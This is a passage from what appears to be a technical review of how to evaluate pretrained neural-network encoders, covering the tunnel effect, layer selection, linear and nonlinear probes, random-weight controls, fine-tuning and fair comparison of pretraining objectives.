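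The tunnel's length depends on both the network and the task. When layers were added to a simple network, the tunnel grew longer but still started at layer 4. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel, and transfer began to fall at a later layer. The tunnel layers still contribute to the network's accuracy, which dropped substantially when they were reset to their initial weights.

The boundary can also depend on the threshold used. In a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 20 with a 95% threshold and at layer 29 with a 98% threshold. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) identifies neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel. It also examines whether the effect is weaker after training on large datasets, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues studied only small ones.

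Skean and colleagues found that the best layers of autoregressive models were often the most compressed, which seems to be the opposite of what Masarczyk and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different kinds of compression. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which features varied across images, while Skean and colleagues found less variation among the words of one text. A layer can represent all the words in a text similarly and still keep different texts far apart.

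The tunnel plausibly explains why middle layers can transfer better than the last in networks trained on a few classes, but it does not apply directly to contrastive encoders. A contrastive loss trains the network to distinguish individual images, which puts less pressure on it to compress its features to a few directions.

### Width and the order of averaging

Some outputs within a block have more dimensions than others. In the 307-million-weight ViT, the residual stream has 1024 numbers per patch and the activation has 4096, so a probe on the activation has four times as many weights to fit. Odonnat and colleagues tested the effect of width by probing the linear layer just before the activation, whose output is as wide as the activation's. In all four families, this layer did slightly worse on average than the residual stream, even though its output is wider. They conclude that width alone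 cannot explain the gain.

This comparison rules out only part of the explanation. The linear layer's 4096 outputs are weighted sums of 1024 inputs, so they give a linear probe no new linearly independent features. The activation function is nonlinear, so its 4096 outputs can all be linearly independent. A better control would expand the residual stream to 4096 features with a random nonlinear layer.

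The activation function also acts before the probe averages over patches. Suppose a feature is +1 on ginger fur, −1 on grey fur and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph with equal areas of ginger and grey fur, the feature averages to zero, as it does in a photograph without a cat. If the network first sets negative values to zero, the two averages differ. Averaging the residual stream can therefore lose information that the individual patches still contain.

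For vision models, the gain from reading an activation is weak evidence that the last block has discarded anything. The gains from reading earlier blocks are better evidence of specialisation, but they also appear after training on labels, word prediction and image prediction, so they do not indicate a problem specific to contrastive losses. A more specific finding for contrastive image-text training is that Perception Encoder's later layers favour a summary of the whole image over spatial detail.

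### Choosing and combining layers

If different tasks need different layers, a user can choose one layer for each task or combine several. A simple way to combine them is to learn one weight per layer and sum the weighted layers. All the features in a layer then share a weight, so this method cannot include colour information from an early layer without also including that layer's other features.

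Head2Toe (Evci et al., 2022) instead uses labels from the new task to select features from across the network. Odonnat and colleagues write that it helps more when the new data are further from the pretraining data, which matches their own results. They also cite Evci and colleagues' finding that the larger number of features could not alone explain the improvement.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select whole layers in a method called LOES. It works as follows:

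1. Fit a linear predictor of the new task's labels to each layer, using a modest sample of the training data, and pick the layer with the best score.
2. Remove from every other layer whatever the chosen layer can predict linearly.
3. Pick the layer whose remaining features best predict the labels that the first choice did not explain.
4. Repeat until the desired number of layers is reached, then join their features.

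If the first layer already provides a cat's shape, for example, another layer that provides only shape will score badly, while one that adds colour can score well. The score also penalises overlap with the chosen layers and rewards features that vary about equally in all directions.

Batra and colleagues report that LOES consistently beat standard ways of using an encoder, with larger gains in deeper models. On a CLIP encoder and photographs of cars, it chose middle layers, where the features varied in the most directions. It chose those layers partly by design, because its score directly rewards evenly spread features.

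## What linear probes, nonlinear probes and fine-tuning each reveal

A frozen encoder's score depends on the kind of probe and the layer it reads. A small nonlinear probe, usually a network with one hidden layer, can extract some of the nonlinearly encoded information that a linear probe misses. If the nonlinear probe also fails, the information may be absent, or extracting it may require a larger probe or more labels.

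Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a high score afterwards does not show that the frozen encoder's output contained the feature. Fine-tuning can rebuild the feature from earlier layers that still carry it, or learn it from the labels. A low score means either that the pretrained weights were a poor starting point for this task and this many labels, or that the input never contained the answer.

Each test also needs an untrained network for comparison. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, define the gain from pretraining as

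$$\Delta = s\,\big[M(\text{pretrained}) - M(\text{control})\big]$$

where $M$ is the score and $s$ is 1 for accuracies and −1 for errors. For a probe, the control is a frozen encoder with random weights. For fine-tuning, it is the same architecture trained from scratch on the task.

### What a linear probe finds in a random encoder

Random encoders can score surprisingly well on linear probes, because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show this with a simulation that passes two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. When the network had random weights and about 100 outputs, a linear regression on those outputs recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

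They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the features from the two numbers. In networks with 1024 outputs, the numbers explained 99% of the features' variance after training with weight decay, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with random weights. The forward regression, from features to numbers, was almost perfect in all three cases. A linear probe can therefore recover a feature that makes up only a small share of the representation. A small share matters when labels are scarce, but it is not a defect in itself, because an encoder that records many attributes cannot give each of them a large share.

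### Labels, scaling and the probe's own settings

Small features need large weights, which most probes penalise so that they do not fit noise. Ridge regression, for example, adds $\alpha$ times the squared weights to the total squared error. If a feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is uncorrelated with the others, a probe with $n$ examples gives it only a fraction of the weight it should have:

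$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose a coat-colour feature has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is uncorrelated with the encoder's other features. A linear probe with ridge penalty $\alpha = 1$ keeps a fraction 0.56 of the feature's unpenalised weight when trained on 500 examples, and 0.99 when trained on 50,000. The same encoder therefore looks much worse at colour when the probe has fewer training examples.

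A fixed penalty can even reverse a comparison. Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, studied recordings from sensors that measure the pulse by shining light on the skin. They compared two general-purpose time-series models, MOMENT and Chronos-2, with random-weight copies of the same networks. The table gives the median difference in $R^2$ over 15 tasks when every probe had a penalty of 1. ($R^2$ falls below zero when a probe does worse than always predicting the average, so differences can exceed 1.)

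| Training examples | MOMENT minus random weights | Chronos-2 minus random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +0.70 | −1.18 |
| 1,500 | +0.13 | −0.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

When Kataria and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each encoder by cross-validation, MOMENT matched random weights and Chronos-2 beat them by 0.05. Without this tuning, MOMENT wrongly appears far better than random weights when there are few examples, and Chronos-2 far worse. The best penalty was 32 for MOMENT and 100 for its randomly initialized copy, and 100 for Chronos-2 and 3 for its randomly initialized copy.

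Linear-probe scores on images also depend on the probe's settings. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) used DINO's linear-probe settings on its own networks and got much lower accuracy than nearest-neighbour tests had suggested. Other research groups try from 30 to more than 100 settings per encoder, so a published score partly reflects how many settings the group tried.

### What fine-tuning carries over

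To examine which features survive fine-tuning, *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* pretrains ResNet-50 networks on six kinds of data, using either MoCo v2 or each dataset's own labels. It then fine-tunes every layer to detect objects in Pascal VOC photographs. The table compares average precision on that task with the accuracy of linear probes for the ImageNet classes.

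| Pretraining images | MoCo v2, ImageNet probe | MoCo v2, detection | Labels, ImageNet probe | Labels, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.28 million) | 67.5% | 48.5 | 77.3% | 46.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet (128,000) | 58.9% | 45.5 | 57.8% | 42.4 |
| Scenes (2.4 million) | 57.1% | 46.7 | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| Celebrity faces (163,000) | 40.1% | 45.3 | 30.3% | 37.5 |
| COCO photographs (118,000) | 50.6% | 46.1 | 57.8% | 53.3 |
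| Computer-generated streets (365,000) | 13.5% | 37.4 | 30.2% | 40.2 |

Contrastive pretraining on faces worked almost as well for detecting buses and sheep as pretraining on a similar number of ImageNet photographs, although their linear-probe scores differed by 19 points. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on thousands of images mainly transfers low- and mid-level features, such as edges and textures, and that the last layers overfit the content of the pretraining data. Pretraining on generated street scenes, whose fine detail differs from that of real photographs, gave worse detection, which supports this conclusion.

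However, the experiment is indirect because it changed the pretraining data and did not transfer the lower and upper layers separately, which Yosinski and colleagues had done. Street scenes are also less varied than ImageNet, which could partly explain their poor result. And if fine-tuning has enough labels to relearn the high-level features, similar final scores are weak evidence of how useful those features were at the start.

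How well label training transferred depended much more on the match between the two tasks. COCO's labels mark objects with boxes, as Pascal VOC's do, and training on them gave by far the best detector. The label-trained network was also slightly ahead of MoCo v2, at 74.5% against 73.3%, in a few-shot test where the networks trained on 64 classes of Mini-ImageNet and then had to recognise new classes of the same kind from five images each. When the networks trained on celebrity faces and then had to locate eyes, noses and mouths, training on identity labels gave a higher error, 6.3% against 5.8%, because a person's identity is little help in locating their features in a picture.

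### Rebuilding photographs from features

On Pascal VOC, the contrastive network outperformed the label-trained one only because it located objects more precisely. Both networks scored 76.8 when a predicted box had to overlap the true box by half to count as correct. When the required overlap was three quarters, the contrastive network scored 52.7 and the label-trained one 48.9.

To see why, the researchers tried to rebuild photographs from the features in each encoder's last block. They trained a separate network to turn fixed noise into an image whose features matched those of the original photograph. Large regions were wrong in the images rebuilt from the label-trained encoder, apparently because its features concentrated on the parts of an object that identify its class. The contrastive encoder gave more complete images, with objects at the right size and place, despite training on random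 crops. It reproduced hue poorly, as expected after training with colour distortion. Over 1000 photographs, the average perceptual distance from the original was 5.59 for the contrastive encoder and 6.43 for the label-trained one.

Reconstruction gives more direct evidence of lost information than a linear probe can, because it does not require the features to have a particular form. But a bad reconstruction can also mean that the search for a matching image failed. The features here were also a 7 × 7 grid, taken before the network averages over positions. The result therefore does not show that the averaged features, which most probes use, still record where things are.

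The remedy was to use the labels only to remove images of the same class from the negatives, so that training neither pulls members of a class together nor pushes them apart. This raised MoCo v2's detection score from 48.5 to 48.8 on Pascal VOC and from 38.7 to 39.4 on COCO. In the few-shot test, the modified network reached 77.2%, ahead of both other networks.

Contrastive pretraining had a narrower advantage than the Pascal VOC results suggest. On COCO and street scenes from Cityscapes, pretraining with labels did as well or slightly better once it used similar augmentations. Extending pretraining with labels from 90 to 400 epochs also raised its Pascal VOC score from 45.4 to 47.7.

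### Reuse in newer encoders

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that fine-tuning preserves more of some encoders than of others. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) measured how much full fine-tuning changes the dominant directions of a pretrained network's layers. On an index where 1 means no change, strong vision models such as DINOv3 stayed close to 1, while models for satellite images averaged about 0.55. Strong encoders may therefore pass on more than edges and textures, although the new task does not necessarily use the directions that survive. The two groups of models were also tested on different benchmarks, which makes their scores harder to compare.

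Content also seems to matter more in some fields than the face experiment suggests. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on prostate scans. Pretraining helped most and saved the most training time on tasks close to the pretraining objective.

Anguita and Locatello (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that the relative size of the initial weights in different layers affects whether fine-tuning can both reuse features and refine them. Two encoders with equally good frozen features could therefore perform differently after fine-tuning. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) found that a trained network still encodes some input features that are irrelevant to its task, and traces this to the network's random initial weights. Some of what a probe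 finds may therefore come from those weights rather than from pretraining.

### Three tests on the same time-series encoders

Major and colleagues ran all three tests on the same encoders. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer with each of seven objectives, including contrastive learning, DINO, masked reconstruction and forecasting, on about 680,000 stretches of real measurements. The table shows how often a pretrained encoder beat its untrained control across all pairs of objective and dataset.

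| Task | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalous events | 33 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Classification | 29 of 63 | 25 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
| Forecasting | 9 of 49 | 11 of 35 | 3 of 35 |

In classification, pretraining won less than half of the comparisons with linear probes but two thirds after fine-tuning, so linear probes alone would understate its value. For forecasting, training from scratch was almost always better. The anomaly detection results also depend on how detections are scored. Under two other scoring methods, linear probes beat the control in only 19 of 35 cases.

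Nonlinear probes helped less with forecasting than the table suggests, because Major and colleagues used them on only five of the seven datasets. Trained encoders beat random weights in 9 of 35 comparisons on those five datasets with linear probes, and in 11 of 35 with nonlinear ones. They never won on the other two datasets, where only linear probes were used. Nonlinear probes clearly helped one objective, removing noise from signals. An encoder trained this way beat random weights on two of the five datasets with a linear probe and on all five with a nonlinear one, as we would expect if it held useful information that a linear probe can't read. In classification, trained encoders won less often with nonlinear probes, partly because those probes also improved the random encoder on eight of nine datasets.

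Individual datasets show larger reversals. The next table gives accuracies on FaceDetection, a two-class dataset of brain recordings. LeJEPA is an objective that pulls two views together while keeping the codes spread out.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | 54.5% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| DINO | 51.8% | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| LeJEPA | 61.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |

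Although DINO's frozen features did worse than random ones under both probes, its weights were the best starting point for fine-tuning. LeJEPA had the best frozen features but scored ten points lower after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned score is not an upper limit on the score from frozen features. Major and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every encoder in classification, and a lower learning rate might have preserved LeJEPA's advantage.

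### A pretrained encoder no better than random weights

In the heart-signal benchmark, MOMENT's frozen features were statistically indistinguishable from those of a random network. With tuned linear probes, the median difference in $R^2$ was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.017. Kataria and colleagues got similar results at every layer, with different ways of averaging the features and with a larger version of the model. Nonlinear probes also led to the same result, so it is also unlikely that the features contain useful information that a linear probe can't read.

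MOMENT's weights were still a useful starting point for further pretraining. Kataria and colleagues pretrained encoders on 9.6 million pulse recordings, starting from either MOMENT's weights or random ones, and tested the frozen encoders along the way. After 2000 steps, the encoders started from MOMENT were better on about 12 of 15 tasks, with a median gain of 4.6%. Most of this lead disappeared with further training. In one additional run, they replaced MOMENT's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread in each part of the network. On the nine tasks with the clearest signal, this produced about half of the early gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the scale of the weights, which fits Anguita and Locatello's theory.

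MOMENT would have looked like a success without the random control. In the benchmark's main comparison of four model families, it had the highest average classification score with a frozen encoder, 70.4%, and Chronos-2 had the lowest, 61.6%. That comparison used a different classifier, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those from the tuned probes. A ranking of pretrained models cannot show how much of any score came from pretraining. This ranking also did not predict the results of fine-tuning, which raised one version of Chronos-2 from 30.6% to 88.0% at recognising people by their pulse.

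None of these encoders extracted any signal on another 30 regression tasks. The recordings may not contain enough information for those tasks, since blood potassium levels, for instance, may have little effect on the pulse.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an encoder seems to have lost the information needed to sort cats into ten equally common coat patterns. The accuracies in this example are invented. A linear probe on the last layer scores 60%, a nonlinear probe on the same layer 72%, and a linear probe on a middle layer 73%. Fine-tuning reaches 90%, training from scratch 88%, and a linear probe on a frozen random encoder 35%. The table compares these results with the three versions of the claim that information is missing.

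| Comparison | Erased throughout the network | Present but tangled | Missing only from the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, linear (60) with random encoder (35) | Excludes total loss | No evidence | Excludes total loss there |
| Last layer, nonlinear (72) with linear (60) | Excluded for these 12 points | Supported | Excluded for these 12 points |
| Middle layer, linear (73) with last layer, linear (60) | Excluded for these 13 points | Possible | Possible |
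| Middle layer, linear (73) with last layer, nonlinear (72) | No evidence | Supported | Not needed to explain the gap |
| Fine-tuned (90) with trained from scratch (88) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Tangling is the best explanation for the gap between the middle and last layers, but it isn't certain, because two probes can have the same accuracy and classify different cats correctly. If a probe on both layers together scored well above 73%, each layer would hold information that the other lacked or held in a form the probe couldn't use. If a nonlinear probe on the middle layer reached 85%, the last layers would probably have dropped some information.

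The fine-tuned score is the highest but the least informative about the pretrained features, because training from scratch on the same labels gets within two points of it. It does show that the photographs contain enough information to predict the labels. The information behind the 17-point gap between the middle layer and the fine-tuned network could have been lost early in the encoder, or it could still be there in a form too complex for the probes to extract. Repeating both runs with 1% of the labels would reveal more about the value of the pretrained weights, but MOMENT shows that weights can be useful for fine-tuning without producing useful frozen features.

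### Comparing two objectives fairly

To attribute a difference in transfer to the pretraining objective, everything else has to be equal or separately tuned:

- Use the same pretraining data, architecture and computing budget for both encoders. Augmentations need particular care. With horizontal flips alone, MoCo v2 scored only 6.4% on ImageNet and the label-trained network 70.9%, so a set of augmentations that suits one objective can ruin the other.
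- Give both objectives the same tuning budget, not necessarily the same settings. One of the objectives that Major and colleagues tested collapsed to a constant code with two common optimisers and trained stably with a third.
- Choose the layer, the probe's penalty and the learning rate separately for each encoder, on validation data.
- Run a random frozen encoder through every probe, and train the same architecture from scratch with the labels used for fine-tuning.
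- Repeat the tests with different numbers of labels and several random seeds, on tasks that are close to the pretraining task and on tasks that are far from it.
- Try the evaluation procedure that the rival method was designed for. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) did this for its own method, Bootleg, and the older I-JEPA. Under I-JEPA's procedure, Bootleg still led by 7 to 13 points at all three model sizes, so the choice of probe had not created its advantage.
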